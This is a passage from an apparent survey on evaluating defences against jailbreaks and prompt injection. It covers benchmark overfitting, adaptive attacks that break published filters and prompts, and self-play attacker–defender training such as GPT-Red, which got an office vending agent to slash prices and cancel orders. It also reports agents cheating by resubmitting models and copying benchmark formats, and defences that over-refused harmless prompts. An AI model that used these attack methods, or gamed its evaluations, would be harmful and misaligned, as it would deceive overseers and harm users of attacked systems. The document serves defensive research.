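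Biswas then investigated the cause. The detector gave a set of harmless-sounding injected instructions an average attack probability of 0.52 when they stood alone and 0.07 when they were inside a document. Length didn't explain the drop, because the average was 0.007 with 600 characters of ordinary text around the instructions but 0.600 with meaningless padding of the same length. The detector seems to rely on whether the surrounding text looks normal, which is a poor guide when attackers hide instructions in normal documents. Whether this counts as overfitting depends on the training data. If it contained few such documents, its coverage was just too narrow.

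### Benchmark gains that carried over

A defence optimised against public benchmarks isn't always overfitted to them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents optimise defences against such benchmarks. Ten teams of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, each worked on a different problem, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. Each team proposed ways to train a small open model, checked the trained model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks, and tried again, usually more than 150 times.

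For each benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

$$\mathrm{closed}(b)=\frac{\mathrm{score}_b-\mathrm{baseline}_b}{1-\mathrm{baseline}_b}$$

A model that rose from 60% to 90% would have closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents maximised the geometric mean of this fraction across the benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so they couldn't succeed by raising a single score. The best method closed 67% of the gap for jailbreaks and 79% for prompt injection.

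Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark for each problem hidden from the agents. For all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The one for jailbreaks used a family of attacks that the agents hadn't optimised against and graded replies differently. The methods chosen for further testing also did better on almost all of the multi-turn audits, in which another model generates new scenarios and talks to the target for up to five turns. The audits are a cleaner test than the hidden benchmarks because nobody had used them to choose a method.

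The agents never saw the test prompts, and a monitor rejected any method that trained on benchmark data, so the study excludes contamination. It shows only that developers can tune against scores many times without losing the benefit elsewhere. A developer who uses a public suite can read the test prompts and train on them.

The variety of benchmarks also mattered. When a team optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but closed only 2.0% on a second and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. Chen and colleagues repeated this with three jailbreak benchmarks, assigning one to each team. Each team improved its score on its own benchmark, but on average the scores on the others hardly changed. Some methods made the model refuse more prompts of every kind, and in the worst case it answered only 6% of harmless ones. A separate check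 for over-refusal ruled these methods out.

These narrow methods may not be overfitted in the strict sense. The test prompts were hidden, so a method that closed 70.9% of the gap would probably do about as well on new prompts from the same benchmark. But it protected the model against only one kind of attack, so a developer who reported only that benchmark would still give a misleading picture of the model's safety.

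The last gains on the benchmarks may have improved safety less than the first. For prompt injection, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different places in the ranking, scoring them from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 8.7. The method near the bottom of the ranking scored 7.8, the one at the 10th percentile 5.6, the middle one 2.5 and the winner 2.1. The small difference between the middle method and the winner could be due to overfitting, but the audits may also have been too noisy to measure a small improvement. Chen and colleagues don't choose between these explanations.

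Some agents tried to overfit on purpose. A review found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score, and one resubmission reached the top three by luck. In ten others, the agent wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format. None of the 39 became a reported method.

### A matched test set

To isolate overfitting, testers need new attacks that differ from the public ones only in ways that shouldn't matter. The simplest way to get them is for a suite's makers to write 1,000 attacks, publish a random 500 and keep the rest secret. The two halves then differ only by chance. If a defence stops about 90% of the attacks, a gap of more than about four percentage points between its block rates on the two halves would be hard to explain by luck.

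A control makes the comparison safer. Suppose $d$ is the defence under test and $c$ is an older one that its developers finished before the suite came out. Then the excess drop is

$$O=\big[D_{\text{pub}}(d)-D_{\text{secret}}(d)\big]-\big[D_{\text{pub}}(c)-D_{\text{secret}}(c)\big]$$

If the secret half is harder, both defences should do worse on it, and most of the difference in difficulty cancels out. The makers have to keep that half secret and should rarely report scores on it, because developers who keep getting scores back can tune against a hidden set too.

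A random split can't detect reliance on style, because both halves have the same style. The official test sets in Fomin's study had this weakness. To detect such reliance, a second team should write new prompts to the same specification, using the same attack methods, kinds of goal and share of harmless prompts, but its own wording and format. The harmless prompts should look like the attacks, so if the attacks arrive in emails, many of the harmless prompts should be emails too.

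Testers can also change one part of a prompt at a time. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, found that nearly all the public examples of one suffix attack contained the same request, so a detector could have done well on them by recognising that request. The researchers combined the attack's existing template and suffixes with 850 different requests, and also tested the requests without the suffixes. They didn't optimise the suffixes again, so some of the new prompts may no longer work as jailbreaks, but they still test whether a detector recognises the attack.

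A suite may contain several versions of one prompt, so an ordinary split can put near-copies in both the training and test data. *Gate AI* (2026) checks for this by running cross-validation twice, once with an ordinary split and once with near-duplicates kept in the same fold. If the score is lower in the second run, some of the first score came from test prompts that nearly matched training prompts.

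The meaning of a drop depends on what the testers changed:

| Difference between the public and new prompts | What a drop suggests |
|---|---|
| Only which prompts the makers published | Contamination, or tuning to the published prompts |
| Wording and format | Reliance on the dataset's style |
| Seed goals | Reliance on particular requests |
| Attack methods | Narrow coverage, which is a different problem from overfitting |

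Young's new prompts differ from the public ones in all four ways, so the cause of Qwen3Guard's drop is hard to identify.

Automatic generators make matched test sets much easier to produce, because a rerun with only new random choices keeps the same goals and attack methods. That is a weakness when renewing a suite, but it helps detect overfitting because a new kind of attack can't explain why a defence does well on the first edition and badly on the second.

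## Fixed suites compared with attacks adapted to the defence

A defence can do equally well on a public suite and a matched secret one and still fail against an attacker who studies the defence. The makers finish both suites before the test begins, but an attacker can watch how the defence responds and change the next attempt. Suppose the library's guardrail blocks any reply that contains the murderer's name. It will pass every test that tries to obtain the name, but a reader who notices what gets blocked can ask for a list of the innocent characters instead.

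Anyone who takes a near-zero ASR on a frozen suite as proof of robustness relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The suite's attacks succeed when the defence isn't there.
2. The defence stops nearly all of them, and the judge has scored the replies correctly.
3. The defence isn't overfitted to the suite, so it would also stop nearly all fresh attacks of the same kind.
4. Real attacks will be like a random sample of attacks of that kind.

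Testers can check the first three premises by running the suite without the defence, having people read the replies, and using a matched test set. The fourth fails once attackers can respond. An attacker who sees one kind of attack fail will switch to another, and can also keep trying. The premise may still hold for people who copy a prompt from a website, try it once and give up.

The earlier formula for several tries per goal still applies, but each prompt now depends on what the defence did before. If $d(p)$ is the response of defence $d$ to prompt $p$, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the attacker's method, the $k$-th prompt for goal $g$ is

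$$p_{g,k}=\mathcal{A}\big(g;\,d(p_{g,1}),\dots,d(p_{g,k-1})\big)$$

Two defences therefore face different prompts even if the attacker, the goals and the number of tries are the same.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) attacked twelve defences: three protective prompts, three methods of training a model on attacks, four filters, and two detectors that rely on information hidden from the attacker. They used gradient search, reinforcement learning, a genetic search guided by a language model, and a public competition with more than 500 participants. They chose the attacks they expected to work best on each defence, so no defence faced all four methods.

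Most of the defences' developers had reported an attack success rate near zero. MetaSecAlign is a model trained to resist prompt injection, and its developers reported 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office and travel tasks while reading material that contains injections. Nasr and colleagues got 5% against the same model with AgentDojo's static attack, which uses a single template, and 96% with their search. Their reinforcement learning attack on jailbreak defences reached 98% against RPO, an optimised protective prompt, and 100% against Circuit Breakers.

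For seven of the defences, they ran both the static template and the search on the same models. The search had up to 800 queries for each of 80 tasks. These are the results for two of the models:

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
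| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden information) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The Protect AI row leaves out some tasks that the filter made impossible for the attacker.

The static template was a weak test. It never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, so its success rate would have been 0% with any defence added, whether or not that defence helped. Some of the difference between the static and adaptive results therefore comes from a poor static attack, not from attackers adapting to a defence.

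Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text. On MetaSecAlign, where the static attack success rate (ASR) was already only 5%, Spotlighting lowered it to 1%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it made almost no difference to the static ASR. The adaptive search reached an ASR of 99% on both models.

PIGuard held up best on Gemini, at 71%, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it.

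Nasr and colleagues conclude that the protective prompts made models no more robust than they were without a defence. The Gemini results fit that conclusion, but Spotlighting cut the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a drop that is hard to attribute to chance with 80 tasks. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

The study left out defences that make an agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted material, because most of the attacks it used couldn't have succeeded against such a design. These defences suit only some tasks, but without them the study doesn't show that every kind of defence fails.

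Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with an automated search on 29 scenarios, each pairing a task with a particular model and defence. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, and at least one person succeeded in every one. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario while the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Still, a person may be able to break a defence that an automated search cannot.

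### Adaptation or just more tries?

Circuit breakers performed very differently against a frozen suite and an adaptive attack. A Llama 3 model with this defence had an ASR of only 7.0% on the Jailbreak Distillation suite, but the reinforcement learning attack succeeded 100% of the time against the same defence. Both tests used HarmBench's goals, but they used different judges and may have used different models. Zhang and colleagues tested the public version based on Llama 3 8B, while Nasr and colleagues don't say which version they attacked.

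The two figures also measure different things. The 7.0% is a share of single prompts, while the reinforcement learning attacker had 32 sessions of five tries at each goal. If every try had an independent 7% chance of success, 160 tries would almost always include a success, even without adaptation. So a model can look very safe on a frozen suite and still fail completely under a sustained attack, but we can't tell from this comparison how much the attacker gained by adapting.

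Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, separated the two effects. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios in which one language model tries to manipulate another, for example into revealing a previous user's password or accepting a paper whose review scores were too low. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and sees the earlier replies, while the target starts afresh each time. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests altogether:

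| Target | ASR after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 4.1% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 3.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 7.3% | 16.8% |

These figures come from a revised version of the paper. In the ICML 2026 abstract, Jain and colleagues gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds. The ASR was still rising when the contests ended, so a longer test would probably have found more failures.

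More rounds also give attackers more tries, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three of the scenarios in which every attacker had 15 tries. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the target's replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without this information succeeded in none. Two of the 13 successes are doubtful because the target approved code that the attacker had repaired, but 11 successes against none is still a clear difference. The experiment was small, but it is good evidence that attackers learn from their failures, beyond any benefit from extra tries.

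In another experiment on three scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% when the target kept the earlier attempts in memory. A real attacker can often avoid this drop by opening a new conversation.

Knowing how a defence works can also help an attacker. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search by Nasr and colleagues reached an attack success rate of 76% without knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge.

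In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences on an agent based on Vicuna 7B and six of them on one based on Llama 3 8B. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time in every case. Protect AI's detector, one of the defences, flagged 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

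These attacks were stronger in general as well as adapted to the defences. With no defence in place, the original injections succeeded only 9% of the time on the Llama agent, far less than the adaptive attacks did against the defended version. For two defences, Zhan and colleagues separated general strength from adaptation. They optimised one set of attack strings against the undefended agent and another against the defence, then tried both on the defended agent:

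| Defence | Agent | ASR, optimised without the defence | ASR, optimised against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | Vicuna 7B | 24% | 76% |
| Filter for improbable text | Llama 3 8B | 22% | 61% |
| Rewording of untrusted text | Vicuna 7B | 53% | 79% |
| Rewording of untrusted text | Llama 3 8B | 8% | 54% |

Adaptation added between 26 and 52 points. It probably matters less for most other defences, because these two exist specifically to disrupt optimised strings.

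### Finding the worst case and ranking defences

Zhan and colleagues also tried each set of strings on the other defences and found that the strings usually worked best on the defence they had been optimised for. An attack like this is suitable for finding out how badly one defence can fail, but not for ranking several defences.

An experiment by Jain and colleagues shows that a fixed attack that beats one model often fails against others. They took 62 sequences of prompts that had succeeded in live contests and replayed each one unchanged, three times against each of the three models. The sequences succeeded 67.2% of the time on the model they had beaten, but only 11.8% of the time on the others.

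| Model the attacks first beat | ASR on Opus 4.6 | ASR on GPT-5.4 | ASR on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 44.4% | 13.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.8% | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.6% | 5.3% | 73.7% |

Attacks found on Opus make Opus look like the weakest model and Gemini the most robust, while attacks found on either of the other models reverse that order. The figures in the first two rows are rough because each row is based on only 12 sequences. But a published benchmark of attacks developed on Opus would be overfitted, and readers would probably conclude that Opus was the least safe of the three models.

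To estimate a defence's worst case, a tester looks for the highest attack success rate (ASR) that an attacker can reach, so searching harder improves the estimate. A ranking, however, depends on the differences between defences, and searching harder on only one of them distorts those differences.

Testers can compare models fairly by giving them all the same prompts, as long as they developed the prompts on none of the models or on all of them equally. With each table row weighted equally, the attack success rate is 16.6% for Opus, 29.5% for GPT-5.4 and 51.4% for Gemini.

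They can also have the same attackers target every model with the same number of tries. The live contests did this and produced the same order. However, the gap between Opus and GPT-5.4 could easily be due to chance, and it reversed under a broader definition of success that also counted secrets in places the main scoring ignored, such as refusals. Under that definition, the attack success rate was 15.2% for Opus and 10.8% for GPT-5.4.

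Even with equal effort, the ranking of targets can depend on which model attacks. When Gemini attacked, it succeeded in 22.9% of contests against itself and 6.7% against each of the other models. When GPT-5.4 attacked, GPT-5.4 and Gemini tied as targets at 6.7%. Using several attackers makes the ranking less dependent on any one of them and helps find worst cases. Together, the three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, although they needed three times as many contests.

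The choice of scenarios also affects how models compare. In a larger test of two scenarios, Opus gave away the previous user's secret in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in 3. But Gemini accepted the low-scoring paper in 26 of 60, and Opus never did, so a benchmark with more scenarios about secrets would make Opus look worse.

Jain and colleagues also compared defences on a larger scale in a public competition. Teams wrote attacking and defending programs for the same model, gpt-oss-20b, and every attacker faced every defence except its own team's, for up to ten rounds per contest. Among the defences with nearly complete records, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 8.5% to 32.2%. Since the model was the same, these differences came from the programs around it.

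Success rates are much harder to compare when attackers choose how to spend their effort. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, 28.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, and 43.7% with Spotlighting. I doubt Spotlighting made the model weaker. Participants earned more points for shorter attacks, so many probably kept submitting trimmed versions of attacks that already worked.

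### Objections to adaptive tests

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that their results for the twelve defences aren't all comparable, because they used different benchmarks and attacks. For example, PIGuard's 71% is for prompt injection and Circuit Breakers' 100% is for jailbreaks, so the two figures don't show which defence is better. Nasr and colleagues aimed to show that the usual evaluations are misleading, which only required breaking defences that had seemed robust.

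Another objection is that the search had too much information. When it attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score, which an attacker can use to judge how close a blocked attempt came to getting through. Many real systems don't reveal this score. Nasr and colleagues want defences to face attackers who know the design, but the participants in their competition beat every challenge with less information. They could watch what the agent did but didn't know whether it had a defence. Hiding the score also does little to protect a publicly available filter, since attackers can run their own copy. Of the four filters, only Google's Model Armor is proprietary.

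Zhan and colleagues went further and gave their attackers full access to the agent and the defence. They acknowledge that attacks with less access also need testing, and that combining defences, which they did not test, might give stronger protection. Later results from Nasr and colleagues suggest that combining defences helps only a little. When they added each of the seven defences in the table to MetaSecAlign, the search still succeeded between 64% and 99% of the time.

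The objection about budgets is harder to dismiss. Almost any defence will fail if the attacker has unlimited time and computing power, so breaking one under those conditions may seem to prove little. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether the defences work, not how hard they are to break. They accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does, but only if that amount is far beyond what attackers can manage. A defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors doesn't meet that standard. Their searches didn't need very many queries either. The median number before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence, not counting tasks where the search failed.

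This reply is convincing for systems that attract determined attackers. But a company that mostly faces casual attackers may still want a defence that slows attacks, and a score based on the number of queries needed to break the defence would reflect that benefit better than an attack success rate (ASR). On Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, PIGuard raised the median number of queries from 13 to 46.

A simple defence can also help when attackers have few tries. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the target's instructions, telling it to distrust later additions that contradict the original. Across six scenarios, with up to 15 rounds per contest, the attack success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. In the two scenarios where attackers claimed false authority, successful attacks fell from 23 out of 90 to none, but the target leaked the previous user's secret just as often as before. The added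 paragraph describes a trick much like those in some of the scenarios, so it may be fitted to them, and attackers had at most 15 tries to get round it.

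## Training attackers and defences against each other

Developers can update a defence as attackers adapt to it. They run a generator against the current defence, train the defence on the attacks that succeed, and run the generator against the new version. At the library, the generator might get the chatbot to name the murderer by asking for a newspaper report. The supplier trains the chatbot to leave the name out, the generator then gets the name by asking for a letter from the murderer's lawyer, and the supplier trains on that too.

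A fixed training set can't adapt in this way, because its attacks target the weaknesses of an earlier version of the defence. But a defence in such a loop is trained only on attacks that one generator can produce. After many rounds it may be robust in general, or it may just recognise patterns specific to that generator. It may also lose its resistance to earlier attacks. If training on the lawyer's letter makes the chatbot more vulnerable to the newspaper report, the generator can switch back to the newspaper report, and the two sides can keep repeating the same attacks and defences.

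### When more rounds stop helping

Language researchers ran similar loops with people as the attackers. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a website where people write examples to fool a current model and other people check that the examples are valid. Developers train a stronger model on the results, and the next round begins. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, models that scored above 90% on older tests couldn't exceed 50% on the second and third rounds. For the fourth round, Kiela and colleagues used two models with different architectures as targets, partly so that the examples wouldn't fit one model too closely.

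Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, ask whether models must keep improving as such a benchmark adds rounds. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of all the cases that matter and $\mathcal{D}_0$ the data that the benchmark starts with. In round $t$, developers train a classifier $h_t$ that gets at most a share $\epsilon$ of the current data wrong. Annotators then find all the cases in $\mathcal{D}$ that $h_t$ gets wrong. If $F_t$ is the distribution of those failures, the next round's data are an equal mixture of the starting data and every set of failures so far:

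$$\mathcal{D}_{t+1}=\frac{1}{t+2}\Big(\mathcal{D}_0+\sum_{s=0}^{t}F_s\Big)$$

At the end, all the classifiers vote on each case and the majority wins.

If $\epsilon$ were zero, three rounds would be enough. Each classifier would be right wherever an earlier one had been wrong, so no two would make the same mistake and the majority vote would always be right.

With a small positive $\epsilon$, the classifiers can share a few mistakes. Suppose the starting data match $\mathcal{D}$. Then $h_0$ is wrong on at most $\epsilon$ of all cases. These failures make up half of the next mixture, so $h_1$ can be wrong on at most $2\epsilon$ of them, and the two classifiers fail together on at most $2\epsilon^2$ of all cases. The same reasoning gives at most $3\epsilon^2$ for $h_0$ and $h_2$, and $6\epsilon^2$ for $h_1$ and $h_2$. The vote fails only where at least two classifiers fail, so its error is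 at most $11\epsilon^2$. If each classifier gets 1% of its data wrong, the vote gets at most 0.11% of cases wrong.

More rounds may not improve on this. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds, and any way of weighting the data and the votes, there are situations in which the error stays at or above $\epsilon^2/8$. The cause is forgetting, because every round adds a part to the mixture and shrinks the share of the others. Once there are 100 parts, a classifier that is allowed to get 1% of its data wrong can fail on one whole part, which could be everything that the first classifier got wrong.

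Wrong labels worsen the problem. If more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases have random labels, no classifier can get them right, so annotators keep reporting them as failures and they soon make up a substantial part of the data. Replies that the judge misreads could have the same effect in a loop of attacks.

Shirali and colleagues also offer a more complicated design with a lower error. It treats three rounds and their vote as a single step. The organisers add that vote's failures to the starting data, run another three rounds, and then repeat the process once. A final vote among the three votes has an error of order $\epsilon^3$. With $\epsilon$ at 1%, and ignoring constants, that is one case in a million instead of one in ten thousand. But this design takes nine rounds of annotation and has a floor of its own, at $\epsilon^3/2$. A third level would take 27 rounds, and no study that Shirali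 and colleagues knew of had run more than 20.

They also simulated the simple loop on a set of images and a set of sentence pairs. A perfect score was possible on both, but the vote's error levelled off above zero.

The proof covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that a particular loop will stall after round three. In some ways its assumptions are too favourable to loops that train defences. It assumes that annotators find every failure and that the kinds of case never change, whereas someone may invent a new kind of jailbreak at any time. Developers also tend to deploy only the latest version of a defence, so they lose the protection against forgetting that a vote among all the versions would give.

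Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, prove that no prompt draws a harmful reply if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Suppose a reward model gives a harmful reply a negative score and a plain refusal zero, and the attacker is trained to lower the score while the defender is trained to raise it. The defender could always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least zero. If some prompt still drew a harmful reply, the attacker could use that prompt every time and push the average below zero, which contradicts the equilibrium.

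The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching one exactly is hard. "Harmful" also means harmful according to the reward model. A defender that refused every prompt would satisfy the theorem, so it doesn't show whether the model remains useful.

### What a changing attacker adds

Qi and colleagues trained a guardrail, DARWIN-Guard, against DARWIN-Attack, their growing library of strategies. They started from Qwen3Guard and ran 20 rounds of 500 examples each. For each source prompt, the generator had up to 20 attempts to find a disguise that the current guardrail would misclassify. Another model then discarded any disguise that had changed what the prompt asked for. The guardrail trained on both versions of each remaining prompt, minimising

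$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(G_\theta(\tilde x),y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(G_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

where $x$ is the plain prompt, $\tilde x$ the disguised one, $y$ the correct label for both, and $\mathrm{CE}$ the cross-entropy, which is large when the guardrail $G_\theta$ gives the correct label a low probability.

To find out which parts of the loop mattered, Qi and colleagues trained four other versions with the same budget and number of examples. They compared the average recall on nine public collections of harmful prompts:

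| Training | Average recall |
|---|---|
| None beyond Qwen3Guard's own | 84.7% |
| Fixed set of attacks, made in advance with the final 200 strategies | 89.6% |
| New attacks on the current guardrail, 100 unchanging strategies | 90.3% |
| Growing library that gets no feedback from the guardrail | 91.7% |
| New attacks on the current guardrail, 200 unchanging strategies | 92.5% |
| Full loop | 95.0% |

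With the same 200 strategies, aiming the attacks at the current guardrail gained 2.9 points over preparing them in advance. Letting the library evolve alongside the guardrail added another 2.5 points. These differences are modest, and Qi and colleagues list only one random seed for training, so some of the ranking could be due to chance. They also don't report how often the four other versions flagged harmless prompts, and a guardrail can raise its recall by flagging more prompts overall.

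They saved the attacker and the guardrail at seven stages and ran every attacker against every guardrail. Later attackers did better against early guardrails. For example, the attacker with 150 strategies beat the guardrail from the 50-strategy stage on 84% of HarmBench's goals. Later guardrails also resisted early attackers better, so there was little sign of the forgetting that can stall a dynamic benchmark. But all seven attackers come from the same growing library of strategies, so the comparison shows progress within the loop, not robustness to other generators.

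The attacker benefits from a changing opponent too. In Self-RedTeam, a system built by Liu and colleagues, one language model plays both attacker and defender and learns from both roles. When they instead trained a model only as an attacker, against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same one of 35 known tactics, and it often wrote about disinformation campaigns whatever the seed goal was. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the attacks. An attacker can keep earning rewards by repeating a trick that beats a fixed defender, but a defender that learns will eventually block it.

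But a changing opponent doesn't guarantee varied attacks. Tava's attackers lost more than a third of their diversity even though the target trained on their successful attacks. Self-RedTeam's attacker wasn't very varied either. Liu and colleagues put its effective number of tactics at 4.6, compared with 1.9 for the model that trained only as an attacker.

### GPT-Red and its many defenders

The largest of these loops is OpenAI's. *GPT-Red*, published in July 2026, describes an attacker that OpenAI trained mainly to find prompt injections. Its researchers started from GPT-5.5 and used roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Each round of training goes as follows:

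1. The system picks a task, such as answering a question from a user's emails, and a defender to carry it out. It also picks a harmful goal, such as sending private data to an outsider, and a place where the attacker may insert text, such as the body of one email.
2. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, studies the results and submits one final attack.
3. Automatic checks give the attacker zero reward if the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real outsider couldn't reach.
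4. The defender carries on with its task, with the attack in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the original task. Both then update.

Rewarding the defender for finishing matters, because it could otherwise learn to stop work whenever an email looked odd.

In smaller experiments, the researchers saved successive versions of both sides and tested them against each other. Later attackers were almost always better at breaking every version of the defender, so they hadn't just learned weaknesses specific to their latest opponent. An attacker that trained alone did better against the defender it had trained on, but worse against others, and was more likely to settle on a few strategies. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' findings. On held-out tests, defenders that trained against a learning attacker improved faster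 and ended up more robust than those that trained against a fixed one, even when the fixed attacker could try out its attacks first.

Self-play with only one defender still often produced attackers with a narrow range of strategies, so OpenAI trained GPT-Red against several. If each defender is robust to different attacks, no single trick beats them all, and the attacker has to learn to probe each one for its weakness. The researchers checked this by training an early version against nine fixed defenders, then trying the attacks that had worked on one defender against the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer and often seemed specific to the defender they had first worked on.

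GPT-Red also succeeded in attacking a system it hadn't trained on, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

### Attacks from outside the loop

A defence that has only learned its own generator's habits should do well against that generator and badly against others. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, provide the cleanest test of this. Their attacker learned to rewrite harmful requests by trial and reward, without seeing any examples of jailbreaks. The defender was Llama 3.1 8B. After each round they tested the defender on five published attack methods that it had never trained on. They gave each reply a harm score,

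$$\mathrm{SR}=(1-r)\,\frac{c+s-2}{8}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $c$ and $s$ rate from 1 to 5 how convincing and how specific the reply is. A refusal scores 0, and the most harmful reply scores 1. The average was 0.479 before training, 0.272 after one round, 0.162 after two and 0.115 after three. Each round helped less than the one before, but the third still cut the remaining harm by more than a quarter.

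They then repeated the first round, but trained the defender on attacks from PAIR instead of the CHASE attacker. In PAIR, a language model revises its prompt after each failure. PAIR is also one of the five test methods, and this defender's harm score on it fell by 72% to 87%. On the other four methods, its average harm score fell by only 9%, compared with 51% for the defender trained against the CHASE attacker. The defence, training procedure and tests were otherwise the same, so this is strong evidence that a defence can overfit to the attacks it trains on, and that a broader attacker reduces the problem.

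Training against the broader attacker still left gaps in the defence. The harm score for PAIR, which adjusts its prompts to the defender's replies, fell by only 20% to 28% in the first round. After the third round it was still 0.22 on one set of requests and 0.28 on the other, about twice the overall average. On one of the two sets, the score for attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data rose from 0.040 to 0.104, which is still low.

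The training loop also made DARWIN-Guard better at stopping unfamiliar attacks. Qi and colleagues kept some families of attack out of the whole process and built a test from 30 of their strategies and 100 harmful requests. The ASR fell from 54% for the guardrail at the 50-strategy stage to 26% at the 200-strategy stage. It was 38% when the attacker got no feedback from the guardrail, and 49% when the library stayed at 50 strategies. But the test attacks were fixed and had not been adapted to the guardrail, so a determined attacker could probably achieve an ASR well above 26%.

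*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one round of generating attacks and training a model to resist them. The Google team used several generators to write thousands of prompt injections that succeeded against the model, paired them with replies that ignored the injection, and trained Gemini 2.5 on the pairs. They then tested Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing injections that generators had optimised against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

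When they ran the generators again, this time against Gemini 2.5, the improvement was much less even. The aim was to make an agent send out the user's passport number. The agent's email tool had appeared in the adversarial training, and its calendar tool hadn't:

| Generator | Tool | ASR, Gemini 2.0 | ASR, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (ordinary language) | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| TAP (ordinary language) | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
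| Actor Critic (ordinary language) | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Actor Critic (ordinary language) | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (random tokens) | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Beam Search (random tokens) | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 resisted almost all the attacks made of random tokens, even with the unfamiliar tool. Against TAP, it did much better with the familiar tool but hardly any better with the unfamiliar one. The 1,799 frozen prompts also used only tools left out of the training, so unfamiliar tools can't explain why their attack success rate was so much lower than TAP's 94.6%. Shi and colleagues say that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

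Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in many ways besides this training, so the table doesn't isolate the training's effect. Shi and colleagues think the newer model's greater capability probably made it easier to attack in ordinary language, which would hide some of the benefit. In the calendar test, adding a prompt that forbids the model to reveal private information cut TAP's success against Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same prompt held Gemini 2.0 to 10.8% without the training, so most of the protection in this test came from the prompt. The prompt also has a drawback, because users sometimes want an agent to share their information.

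Models trained in other loops have also remained vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Liu and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 with X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation. Self-play lowered its success rate from 76–88% to 62–80%. Their training used single prompts, which may explain why it helped more against PAIR, whose success rate on the largest model fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. Qi and colleagues used DARWIN-Attack against four defenders that other researchers had trained in loops of this kind, and it succeeded 92% to 100% of the time. The training may still have made those models more robust, but Qi and colleagues don't report how they did before it.

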